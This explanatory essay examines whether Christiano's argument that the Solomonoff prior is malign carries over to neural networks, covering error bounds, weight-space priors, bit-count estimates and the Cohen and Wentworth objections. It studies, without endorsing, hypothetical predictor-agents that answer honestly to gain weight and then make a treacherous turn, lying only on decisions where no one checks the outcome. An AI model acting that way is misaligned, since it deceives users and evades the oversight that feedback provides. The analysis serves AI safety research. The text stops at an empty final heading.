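# Whether the argument that the universal prior is malign applies to neural networks

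## Solomonoff induction, Bayesian learning on network weights, and what "malign" means

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Given observations written as a string of bits, it predicts the next bit using every computer program that could have printed the string so far, with more weight on shorter programs. Nobody can run it, but theorists often use it to model how a learner with unlimited computing power would generalise from data. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that its predictions would not be safe to rely on, because some short programs simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants who could have reasons to shape the predictions. Neural networks also seem to favour simple explanations of their training data, so people ask whether Christiano's argument applies to them too.

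### The universal prior

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. Suppose such a machine reads its program from left to right, prints output as it goes, and never erases what it has printed. If a fair coin flip decides each bit of the program, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), because all ℓ flips have to match. The universal prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its program is chosen this way. Shorter programs that print x contribute more to M(x). A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program contributes about a millionth.

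*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, gives the example of a learner that has seen 0101. To predict the next bit, the learner looks up M(01010) and M(01011) and rescales them to sum to one. The rescaled values are its probabilities for 0 and 1.

Coin flips can support prediction here because they determine the program, and strings with a short program come up far more often than strings without one. If the flips determined the data directly, Leon Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, every continuation would be equally likely and past data would not help with prediction. Lang also shows that M is a mixture of hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a rule (roughly, a computable one) that assigns probabilities to sequences. Each hypothesis starts with a weight equal to the chance that a random program begins with a code for it. As data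 arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the weights. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

The description length of something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. In the standard version of the theory, a hypothesis has prior weight 2^(−K).

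Description length depends on the machine. Xu illustrates this with an invented language, python^10, in which a programmar has to type every character ten times. The programmer can avoid making the whole program ten times longer by opening with a short command that passes the rest, written in ordinary Python, to an ordinary interpreter. Programs are then only longer by the fixed length of that command. The same holds for any two universal machines. If a c-bit translator lets the second machine run programs written for the first, description lengths on the second exceed those on the first by at most c bits, and prior weights shrink by a factor of at most 2^c.

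That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that for two fixed machines, the disagreement per bit fades as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed and someone can choose the machines afterwards, the two description lengths can differ by any amount. This matters a good deal for Christiano's argument, which compares the weights of rival hypotheses. A 100-bit translator is small by the standards of the theory, but it could change a ratio of weights by a factor of 2^100.

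Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that it never learns by computing its prediction at each step and writing down a bit to which it assigns no more probability than the other. This sequence is itself computable, so no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so it cannot be computable. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far, but there is no general way to tell how much weight is still missing.

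### The bound on total error

Solomonoff induction is attractive because there is a limit on how much worse its predictions can be than those of the data's true source, as measured by expected log loss. Log loss scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1 gives 0. If the source is computable, the expected log loss of Solomonoff induction over all time exceeds that of the source by at most the source's description length, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

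Suppose the shortest program for the endless string 010101… has 10 bits. Coin flips produce this program once in 1,024 tries, so M gives a probability of at least 1/1,024 to every opening stretch of the string, however long. The log losses on the individual bits add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss never exceeds 10 bits. Each time the learner is fully undecided about the next bit, it loses one bit, so this can happen at most ten times. A rival program might print the same pattern for 1,000 bits and then print only ones. It has to contain the number 1,000 as well as the pattern, so suppose it has 25 bits. Both programs fit the first 1,000 bits, and over that stretch the rival has 1/32,768 of the shorter program's weight. The rival is ruled out when it gets bit 1,001 wrong, and including it has added almost nothing to the learner's loss.

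In general, M is a sum over hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any single term: M(x) ≥ w·μ(x), where μ is the true source and w its prior weight. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's loss is at most the source's loss plus log(1/w), which is K bits when w = 2^(−K). For deterministic strings, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, instead bound the total probability that the learner gives to wrong bits. Summed over infinitely many steps, it is at most K ln 2, or about 6.9 in the 10-bit example. They credit Solomonoff (1978) with extending the result to sources that involve chance. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* loosely describes the number of errors as on the order of the source's complexity.

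The proof does not require the prior to favour simplicity. *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, a forum comment on this bound, notes that any prior will do if it gives the true source some weight. That weight determines the size of the bound. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff induction is reliable because it gives some weight to every candidate, not because it prefers short programs. Other kinds of Bayesian learner, such as one whose hypotheses are settings of a neural network's parameters, can therefore have a guarantee of the same form.

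A predictor can be close to Solomonoff induction on average without sharing its error bound. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors ρ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the universal mixture (the expected extra log loss of using ρ when the mixture itself generates the data) is at most η. However small η is, there are infinitely many sources on which some such predictor has a total squared error of the order of K + η·2^K, where K is the source's complexity in bits. If η is one millionth and K is 40, the second term is about 1.1 million. The construction spoils the predictions only on histories that are very rare under the mixture, which keeps the average gap small, but it picks histories that are certain to occur under one particular source. This is a worst case and may be nothing like what training produces.

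### Bayesian learning on a network's weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. (These are different from the weight of a hypothesis in a mixture.) Bayesian learning starts with a prior over weight settings, such as a flat prior over a large box of possible values. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that the network, with those weights, gives to the training labels. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the network posterior, and the learner predicts by averaging the outputs of all settings according to their posterior probability. In practice, no one can compute that average for a large network. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single setting step by step, which raises separate questions. The Bayesian version is still the natural starting point for a comparison with Solomonoff induction because it has the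 same parts, with weight settings in place of programs.

A flat prior over weights is not a flat prior over functions. For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute b·max(0, a·x) for positive inputs x, with a and b each between −1 and 1. Whenever a is negative, the output is zero, so half of the square of possible settings produces the same function. The function 0.1·x comes only from positive pairs whose product is 0.1, which form a curve with no area. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, described the symmetry behind that curve in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024): scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones by the same factor leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Murfet regards this symmetry alone as a boring technicality, but he is interested in the fact that different regions of weight space can have different kinds of symmetry, reflecting different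 ways of modelling the data. In singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such models, a number called the learning coefficient measures the effect.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises 2019 work by Pérez and colleagues, who found that in larger networks the probability of getting a given function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function gets more complex. Ard Louis (2024), a physicist who works on the same question, applies Bayes' rule to functions directly to show why this imbalance persists after training. If two functions both fit the training set exactly, they have the same likelihood, so one keeps in the posterior any advantage it had over the other under random weights.

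The error bound also has a counterpart for network weights. In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) starts from a flat prior over weights and picks any setting w* that predicts well. He then measures the volume of all settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. If that volume is 1/1,024 (2⁻¹⁰) of the whole, the Bayesian learner's total loss exceeds that of w* by at most 10 bits plus ε for each data point. The argument has the same structure as the one for programs. Unlike most results in learning theory, it does not require new inputs to resemble old ones.

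### Simplicity by counting

Program length and volume are more alike than they look, because programs can also gain prior weight by number. Consider a machine whose programs all have exactly N bits, with a flat prior over the 2^N possibilities. If a program uses only its first k bits, the remaining N−k bits can take any values, so 2^(N−k) programs behave identically and together hold a 2^(−k) share of the prior. With N = 5 and k = 2, that is eight programs out of thirty-two, or a quarter. These shares match those of the universal prior, even though the flat prior has no built-in preference for short programs.

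A forum post, *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, asks whether the usual theory rewards simplicity twice, once by penalizing length and again because simple programs have more equivalent versions. Inserting dead code, which the machine never executes, turns a one-kilobit program into nearly 2^1000 different two-kilobit programs. Commenters answered that the theory does not double-count. Two-kilobit programs can also be padded with dead code, so if length is unlimited, padding doesn't change the ratio between the two. The universal prior also penalizes each padded copy for its extra length, so all the copies together add only a small fraction to the original's weight. Counting programs and penalizing length are two ways to produce the same preference for simplicity. Counting is enough when length is limited and the prior is flat, as in a network with a fixed number of weights.

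The parallel has limits. Lang warns that a hypothesis can also get weight from a huge number of long programs without having any short one. For individual strings, a theorem rules out a substantial gap between total weight and what the shortest program's length would suggest, but Lang expects no such theorem to hold for whole hypotheses. So a function that fills a large volume of weight space is simple in one sense, but showing that it has a short description takes further argument. Bushnaq likewise leaves open how closely a flat prior over weights resembles a flat prior over programs. Sterkenburg is more doubtful because every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so showing that networks favour functions that are simple by one particular measure does little to connect them with Solomonoff's prior.

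### What "malign" means

Christiano's argument concerns consequentialists, which here means agents that choose their outputs for their effects on something they care about. The intended model is the hypothesis that the user hopes the learner will find, which predicts the data by describing their real source. Xu's example is a learner predicting what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and read off the typing. Each of these is an intended model of a sort. Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the person would type and produce the right answers because they want the learner to trust them. As long as they keep doing so, the learner cannot use the data to distinguish this program from the others.

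Writers define "malign" in different ways. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth takes it to mean that the prior contains adversarial agents who might attempt an attack. Xu's summary adds the requirements that the agents try to influence the prior and can do so effectively. A commenter on Wyeth's post gives a formal definition, under which an agent in a simpler world is malign towards a learner if, given the learner's observations, the world where the agent simulates those observations to sway the learner is more probable than the real world. The useful definition for comparing learners is close to this one. A prior or posterior is malign if it gives large weight to hypotheses that predict well only in order to influence the user's decisions.

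The claim that a prior includes such hypotheses is separate and much weaker. It is trivially true of the universal prior, which includes every program and therefore any that simulates scheming agents. It may be false for a neural network, because a given architecture may have no weight setting that computes anything of the kind. The claim concerns the prior's support, meaning the functions it includes at all, rather than its inductive bias, meaning how it divides probability among them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports this distinction, which Wilson and Izmailov drew in 2020 for Bayesian neural networks.

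A hypothesis's weight depends on both the inductive bias and the data. If a hypothesis containing an agent has predicted every observation exactly as well as the intended model, the ratio of their weights is still the one the prior gave them. For example, if the intended model takes 1,000 bits, the agent's hypothesis has about a thousandth of its weight at 1,010 bits and about a thousand times its weight at 990 bits. For a network, the same comparison is between the volumes of parameter space that implement each hypothesis.

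Even an agent with a large weight does no harm if it always predicts honestly. It does harm only if it makes false predictions that change what the user does. People sometimes cite the error bound as a reason for trust, as one commenter on Wyeth's post does for a computable version of Solomonoff induction. Another commenter replies that an agent inside the prior can have an excellent average record and still carefully time its false predictions, or make them only about actions the user is unlikely to take.

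The reply is right about the bound. Suppose that the intended model and an agent's hypothesis have equal weight, agree on a million predictions and then contradict each other once. The learner gives the correct outcome a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit, which is well within the bound for a source of any real complexity. The bound adds up losses and counts every data point equally, even though that one prediction may matter a great deal to a user. If someone observes the outcomes, the bound does ensure that such episodes cannot continue indefinitely, because each observed false prediction removes most or all of the weight of the agent's hypothesis. The bound does not give this protection to an unchecked decision, which depends on a prediction whose correctness nobody observes, or observes only when it is too late to matter.

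The worry carries over to neural networks only if three conditions hold. First, some weight settings would have to implement an agent that predicts well in order to gain influence. Second, in the Bayesian case, those settings would need a total posterior probability comparable to that of the intended model; in an ordinary trained network, training would have to arrive at one of them. Third, the agent would need to be able to recognise, from inside the network's computation, a prediction on which a false answer would gain it influence. A preference for simple functions, or occasional bad mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, would not be enough.

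## The argument that Solomonoff induction would be steered by simulated agents

In Christiano's 2016 argument, someone builds a camera for an AI system, records its output as a string of bits, conditions the universal prior on that string, and uses the resulting predictions to make decisions with a lot of money at stake. The user hopes the predictions will come from the intended model, which simulates the physical universe and reads off what the camera records.

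Christiano points out that this program is longer than it may look. The laws of physics might take few bits to write down, but they do not single out a particular camera, so the program also needs directions for finding the camera and a rule for turning the state of its sensor into bits. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so if the universe has 10²⁴ planets, picking out Earth takes about 80 bits. Picking one cubic metre of the Earth takes another 70, and picking the second at which the recording starts, out of 13.8 billion years, takes 59. The total is roughly 209 bits, not counting the rule for reading the sensor. Directions that used landmarks instead of coordinates might be shorter, but they would still need some bits. Christiano claims that another program can print the same string in fewer bits because it leaves finding the camera to the agents it simulates.

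### A short program with agents in it

A short program can produce a large world. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rule fits in a few bytes, yet some starting patterns grow forever. Christiano conjectures that even Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with two to four internal states can run worlds rich enough for life.

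The universal prior does not penalise running time, so a program can run such a world for as long as evolution needs. Xu thinks evolution is likely in many worlds because it is a fairly simple mathematical regularity. Once agents with goals exist, most will find resources useful whatever their goals are, so they will tend to spread, and they control most of the world late in its history. The program contains only the rules, a starting state and an instruction about what to print, and the agents appear when it runs.

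### Indirect specification

The shortest description of something can use an intermediary. In Xu's example language, python^10, a 1,000-letter Python program takes 10,000 letters to write directly, but only about 1,040 if it starts with exec, the command that passes the rest to an ordinary Python interpreter. Xu adds that if python^10 had security properties that Python lacks, its shortest programs would not have them, because the code passed to exec runs in Python.

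A world with agents could serve as exec. The program would not need to specify where the camera is, because the agents could work out what it records. The user would then be relying on whatever those agents want.

Vlad Mikulik put the argument in this general form in July 2018. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of variations on Christiano's argument, lists this restatement. Mikulik's premise is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string takes fewer bits to specify than the intended model. Mikulik concludes that the reasoner's program supplies most of the prior probability of those strings. The conclusion follows from the premise because of how the universal prior weights programs, so any dispute is about the premise.

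Mikulik supports the premise with an existence argument. Suppose a civilisation needs to predict one string, and a second string begins the same way but then departs from it. If the second string has no short natural description, a reasoner and its values could be specified in fewer bits than the string would otherwise need. With no limit on running time, the reasoner could search through a vast number of worlds, find the civilisation, and conclude that making the second string more probable would serve its goals. This suggests that reasoners affect some strings, though Mikulik doubted that they affect all or even most. Christiano's version is more specific and, if it works, more troubling. Its reasoners are the evolved inhabitants of simple worlds, which take few bits to specify, and it is meant to cover data as ordinary as a camera feed.

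### Output channels

A program that simulates a world also needs a rule for what to print, called its output channel. In the Game of Life, the rule might be to print the state of one particular cell every thousand ticks. In Xu's example for our own universe, every hour from the year 2100, the program prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Humanity could choose what this program prints by moving iron on and off the Moon.

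A learner in another universe that used the universal prior would take account of what the program prints, which depends on what the people in the simulated world do, even though no signal passes between the universes. The prior includes the program whether or not anybody has thought of it, so the inhabitants of any computable world already have some effect on the prior. The effect through the iron rule is tiny because the rule is long and specific.

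Agents who want a larger effect need a channel with a short description. They cannot observe which channel a program uses, but Christiano argues that once they know the laws and starting state of their world, they can list the ways of extracting bits from it and work out how many bits each takes to describe. For instance, if a grid world starts with a single live cell, reading the cell at that location is a simple rule, and printing its state is simpler than printing the opposite. The agents can also send a message through many channels at once and concentrate on those that take the fewest resources to control. Weight halves with every extra bit of description, so a few small regions of their world might give them most of the influence they could have, leaving the other regions free for other uses.

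Agents evolve late in their world's history, so they need a channel that starts late. A channel that had been printing since the beginning would have printed a long string of bits before they could control it. Xu notes that specifying a late start need not take many bits, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Alternatively, the program could start printing when a certain rare pattern appears in a certain place, and the agents could produce that pattern whenever they liked. The intended model has the same problem, since it also needs a starting time.

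Most of the agents' guesses about the channel will be wrong. Many programs simulate their world with different output channels, and most of these print something unrelated to the agents' message. Such programs contradict the camera data and drop out of the posterior. The argument works only if the programs in which the agents guessed right have enough combined weight to rival the intended model. Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^(−1000) of all the output rules one could attach to a given physics read off one particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read off the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The agents' channel would then have 2^400 times the weight of the camera's. One reason to expect a gap in that direction is that the agents can put their message where a short rule would find it, whereas the people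 who built the camera were not trying to make it easy to find. Critics dispute whether the agents could know enough about output channels to do this.

### The argument from inside a simulated world

About five years after the original post, Christiano retold the argument as a story, which he warned was not particularly realistic. In it, our civilisation has lasted a very long time and spread through the universe, and it discovers that the laws of physics amount to a Turing machine with 22 states. It has also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations and found that perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to define a universal prior. People in the story see Turing machines as an artefact of how some societies develop computer science, rather than as something profound. The discovery about physics is therefore a clue, though not a decisive one, that their world might exist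 as a hypothesis inside someone else's learner.

The agents already care a great deal about their own world, but they decide to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on this possibility. They study which civilisations use priors that favour a world like the agents' own, what decisions those civilisations face, and how they connect the learner to its sensors. They run physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally, in case the program produces output only under such conditions. They also build a gigantic structure that a different output rule would detect, and vast numbers of cameras for yet another rule, without ever getting feedback on whether any of this works.

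The civilisation in the story can also decide at random whether to make the attempt. If it goes ahead with a probability of 1%, its hypothesis loses only about 7 bits, and 99% of the time it uses no resources on the project. In Christiano's example, the agents' hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, or 99.9% of their combined weight. If the agents halve their chance of acting, their hypothesis still has 500 times the weight, or 99.8% of the total. Agents whose hypothesis is X bits shorter than the intended model stay ahead as long as they act with a probability above 2^(−X). Someone who accepts that the agents have a large advantage in bits, but thinks they would not bother to use it, has to believe that the probability of their acting is below 2^(−X).

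Many civilisations might try the same thing with different goals. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that they would bargain with each other early on and use only the resources they needed to dominate the posterior together.

### Which data the agents imitate

To gain weight, the agents' output has to match the data that the learner actually observes, and they do not know in advance which learner they are dealing with. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, quotes Christiano's original answer. The agents look across the universes they care about for places where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They look especially for versions of the prior that give a lot of weight to the agents' own universe. They pick one of these places at random, with a higher chance for places where they have more to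 gain, and send the bits that they expect the learner there to observe. (Nostalgebraist objects that the agents cannot simulate anyone using the universal prior, because it is uncomputable.)

This way of choosing produces the influence update, which is the number of bits that agents save by assigning probability only to data that feed important decisions. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely data streams, and a thousand of them feed important decisions. A hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the whole trillion gives each stream a probability of one trillionth, which corresponds to about 40 bits. Agents who spread theirs over only the important thousand need about 10 bits, a saving of 30. If the learner's data turn out to be one of the other streams, the agents' hypothesis fails, but they had nothing to gain from that learner.

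The choice of universal machine gives the agents a similar advantage, because their world may be simple on one machine and complicated on another. They can ignore learners on whose machines their world is complicated and devote all their predictions to the others. The agents that pose a threat to a learner are therefore those whose world is simple on that learner's machine.

Christiano also gives a more general version of this reasoning. Let q be the distribution over all the data streams that feed important uses of the prior, weighted by importance. On data drawn from q, no other distribution has a lower expected log loss than q. So if agents imitate q, their hypothesis can only gain weight relative to any fixed rival, on average over the places where predictions matter. At any one place, however, the intended model puts all its probability on the right stream and predicts better than q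 does. Its disadvantage is the number of bits it takes to specify that stream.

A program could in principle save as many bits without containing any agents, by defining the universal prior and restricting it to data that feed important decisions. It would predict as well as the agents and never make predictions designed to manipulate the user. Christiano expects such a program to be longer than one containing agents, because defining the prior in its own language takes more bits than specifying a simple universe. Critics disagree about this too.

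### When the agents deviate

Christiano suspects that some agents would keep making accurate predictions indefinitely. Most would have some agenda and would eventually distort a prediction to serve it, giving up part of their weight in the prior. The usual name for this is a treacherous turn. In a deliberately contrived example, Xu imagines someone using the learner to decide which program to write and run next. The agents might then steer the user towards a program that recreates them in the user's universe.

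Xu argues that the agents' change of behaviour adds nothing to the length of the program that simulates them. The agents decide when to deviate, and the program would run their reasoning anyway. It therefore doesn't need a separate instruction to change its pattern after, for example, 1,000 bits, which would make it longer because it would have to contain the number 1,000.

The agents still have to choose when to predict falsely, because a false prediction reduces their weight if the user observes the outcome. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one reviewer argues that enough data should remove the agents' influence, since Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program. Christiano replies that the problem remains if the user gets no feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognise them, because the agents can then predict honestly everywhere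 else and deviate only on those decisions. He grants that it does not matter much whether the prior is malign if users get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from any catastrophe.

### Counting the bits

Xu tries to quantify the argument, starting with the Game of Life because hobbyists have competed to write it in as few bytes as possible. Their programs range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the shortest, reasoning that the simulated agents can concentrate on learners whose machine happens to describe the agents' world briefly.

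| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | about 4 bytes | 32 | A real 6-byte program, which a friend of Xu's thinks contains about 4 bytes of information |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | Guess that a pattern in an 8×8 box is enough |
| Output channel that the agents can control | at most 2 bytes | 16 | Guess |
| Whole world with agents | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 | Guess, allowing a wide margin around a total of about 16 bytes |
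| Information in the learner's observations | at least a megabyte | about 8 million | Guess |
| Share of universes whose machine suits the agents | one in a million to one in a billion | saves 20 to 30 | Guess |
| Share of decisions that are important | one in a thousand | saves 10 | Guess, which Xu calls conservative |

Only the first row is based on an actual program. Xu has two reference points for the starting pattern, both far from intelligent life. The smallest pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever has 10 cells, and a variant of the game has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself.

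Suppose the intended model takes m bits, the agents' world and output channel take a bits, and the chance that the agents never try adds another d bits. Suppose the agents choose which data to imitate in proportion to the prior's weights, but leave out data that feed no important decision. If this influence update reduces the number of bits they need to pick out the learner's data by u, they need m − u bits. Their hypothesis then takes a + d + m − u bits in total, which is less than the intended model's m bits only if u is greater than a + d.

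Xu's two fractions together save 30 to 40 bits, but even the simplest world in Xu's range takes 80 bits to specify. By this count, most of the saving the argument needs must come from the rarity of important data among everything that programs print. Xu gives reasons to expect important data to be rare: many programs do not simulate universes, many universes have no observers, and few observers ever use the universal prior for an important decision.

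Locating the camera, for example, takes 209 bits. If the agents imitate a billion important data streams equally, and the camera's is one of them, picking it out takes 30 bits, which saves at least 179. Specifying Xu's 16-byte world takes 128 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agents make the attempt adds 10 more. Their hypothesis then needs 41 fewer bits than the intended model, which gives it about two trillion times the weight. But if their world takes 1,000 bytes, that alone adds 8,000 bits, and the intended model gets far more weight unless it is itself far longer than the location arithmetic suggests.

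The megabyte is harder to interpret. Xu argues that describing a world with agents takes at most a thousandth of it, which leaves plenty of room to specify agents who would care about this particular decision. One reader objected that the agents compete with the intended model, which is much shorter than the raw data. Xu answered that the megabyte was the description length of the data, meaning their size after the best possible compression. The comparison still depends on what the megabyte contains. Some of it may be information that the agents can specify in few bits by looking only at important decisions. The rest may be incidental detail, such as random sensor noise, which the agents would have to reproduce bit by bit just as the intended model does. That part cancels out of the comparison, and Xu does not estimate how large it is.

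Christiano's own guess in 2016 was more favourable to the agents. Christiano thought it plausible that, leaving aside programs that print nothing interesting, the agents would start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight. This corresponds to 20 to 30 bits for specifying the agents' world, its output channel and their decision to take part, which Xu's saving of 30 to 40 bits would roughly offset. Christiano thought that the agents were probably the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone used it for a meaningful decision. In later discussion, Christiano also agreed that the whole question depends on the constants. Nobody has measured them, and they change with the choice of universal machine.

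### What the argument requires of a learner

Xu mentions that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks. Any learner, whether or not it uses programs, would have to meet four requirements for the argument to apply to it. They put the conditions already given for neural networks in general form, with the reasoner's motive listed separately:

1. The class of predictors that the learner can represent includes one that works through a goal-directed reasoner. Solomonoff induction meets this requirement trivially. The reasoner does not have to be a civilisation, but its predictions have to come from pursuing a goal.

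2. That predictor gets a posterior weight at least comparable to the intended model's. For Solomonoff induction, this requirement depends on the bit count.

3. The reasoner can recognise unchecked decisions. Christiano's agents have this ability because they can spend as long as they like simulating the learner's surroundings.

4. The reasoner has a motive to influence those decisions. A reasoner could be an excellent predictor and know exactly which decisions go unchecked, yet care only about its own world, or about being accurate. Christiano's agents care about what happens in other universes, and believe that their choices make a difference there. When Christiano defended the argument in later discussion, the main remaining doubt was whether any advanced civilisation would be motivated to do this.

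## Objections to the argument for Solomonoff induction, and the replies

Critics of Christiano's argument accept that the universal prior includes programs with agents in them, but dispute how much weight those programs get or whether the agents could use that weight. Most of the debate took place in forum posts and their comments, and some critics moved towards Christiano's position during it.

### The cost of deviating

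One objection is that a program has to be longer if it predicts accurately at first and then deviates. Xu replies that the agents themselves choose when to deviate. This answers the objection about length, but a related disadvantage remains.

Many programs contain agents, and the agents would not all lie about the same decision. Suppose that agents hold 99.9% of the posterior weight, and that 1/32 of that weight belongs to agents that lie about the decision the user now faces. The false outcome then gets a probability of about 3%, and most of the remaining probability comes from honest agents. Even if agents outweighed the intended model by more, the probability of the false outcome would stay at about 3%.

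Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, guessed 5 bits, or one in 32, for this step in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. Cohen expected most agents who cared about their world's output to want only to keep their simulation running, while Christiano expects most of them to have an agenda. The objection therefore limits how far agents could move a single prediction, but it does not rule out that they would outweigh the intended model.

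### Enough data, and decisions that data cannot check

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a review of Xu's summary. The error bound implies that no computable predictor does better than Solomonoff induction in the long run in any computable world. Agents lose weight whenever the learner's data expose one of their predictions as false, even if they concentrate on learners whose machines favour them. Someone who gives the learner enough data before relying on it should therefore be safe, but nobody can say how much is enough because the bound contains an uncomputable constant.

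Wentworth reconciled Christiano's argument with the theorem by pointing out that the theorem covers only computable worlds. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the theorem does not cover a world whose future depends on what the learner predicts. In such a world, someone could use a copy of the learner to find out what the original will predict, and then make the opposite happen every time. The theorem also does not cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a reward to maximise, because AIXI's actions affect the data it receives. Wentworth concluded that Solomonoff induction is malign in particular environments, and expected the problem to disappear once theorists had a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

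Christiano's reply about unchecked decisions does not depend on such an environment. If a user asks 10,000 questions and learns the true answer to 9,990 of them, agents who can pick out the other ten can lie about those and keep all their weight. Christiano also doubted that a better theory of self-reference would help. Replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle (a randomised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it) seemed to leave the same problem.

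Wentworth liked this account better than his own and made it more precise. Feedback matters because of the information it carries. To remove the agents' influence, the user needs to know the right answer to examples from every class of decision that an agent in the prior could recognise. The user might construct those examples in advance, or collect them during use if the early mistakes are survivable. The large-data objection succeeds if and only if the user can do this for every such class.

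Christiano also conceded that the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. A learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than its user is a poor use of computing power, since the user is presumably trying to be as smart as that power allows.

### What the agents can know about their output

In a 2021 response, Cohen argues that the inhabitants of a simulated world cannot know what their Turing machine outputs. The machine simulates their world on its work tapes and prints on an output tape that it cannot read. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can never observe what the machine prints. They cannot deduce it either, because for every machine that writes 1 at some step, there is an equally simple one that writes 0 instead.

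Cohen gave the example of a machine with two work tapes, one input tape, a binary alphabet and ten internal states. There are 2³ × 10 = 80 situations in which the machine might print something, and in each it can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

The inhabitants could infer that if they exist because someone is running their machine as a successful predictor, its output must have matched some real data stream so far. Cohen thought the sensible response would be to change nothing. A civilisation that believed this would see a treacherous turn as suicide, because the first false output would end the simulation.

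Christiano answered that the same agents appear in infinitely many programs that print different things, so they do not think of themselves as living in one machine whose survival is at stake. They want to raise the total weight of the programs that print their message, and they can ignore the output rules they cannot control, which are the great majority. The intended model has trouble with output rules too, because none of Cohen's 3⁸⁰ rules reads a camera on Earth, and a machine that did would need many more states. The comparison is therefore still Christiano's original one, between reading a camera and reading a signal that somebody designed to be easy to find.

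The symmetry between 0 and 1 does not help Cohen much either. Suppose the agents encode the camera's data using two frequencies of light, and a program reads the frequencies the wrong way round. The program prints the opposite of each bit in the camera's data, starting with the first, so it drops out of the posterior and cannot later turn a false prediction into a true one.

Cohen then conceded that inhabitants have a little control. By writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, they make that string more likely to appear in the output. The remaining disagreement was about the rival program that makes the influence update directly, without any agents. Cohen roughly guessed how many bits each side needs, excluding those both need to pick out the learner's own data.

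| What the program has to specify | Cohen's guess (bits) | Cohen's range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The output has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess a controllable output correctly | 40, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 |
| They decide to imitate data from important decisions | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **All five steps** | **96, later 81** | |
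| Direct program for the influence update | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On the later figures, the direct program is 51 bits shorter, which gives it about two quadrillion times the agents' weight. But the ranges are wide enough that this could be reversed, since the lowest values for the five steps add up to 44 bits and the range for the direct program goes up to 100.

Christiano disagreed with several rows of the table. Cohen's last two steps imply that about one civilisation in a million tries to manipulate the prior, which Christiano found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Christiano also proposed a shorter route for the agents, which replaces the first three rows. If one program may search through worlds for important predictors, another may search for patterns that agents built to be found. Christiano thought the second search was clearly simpler. Cohen's first impression was that the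 two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

Christiano expected the direct program to be long because of the overhead of defining a prior in its own language. Cohen replied that agents face the same overhead. Any world that supports an advanced civilisation can also support general computation, so a simple world should produce the required computation by itself about as readily as it produces agents.

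Cohen's claim that agents could have no deliberate influence did not hold up in the exchange. The remaining question is whether the direct program is shorter than the one that contains the agents, and nobody has written either. The answer affects more than the agents' weight. If the direct program is shorter, the learner gets the benefit of the influence update from a hypothesis that never makes deliberately false predictions.

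### Simulating an uncomputable learner

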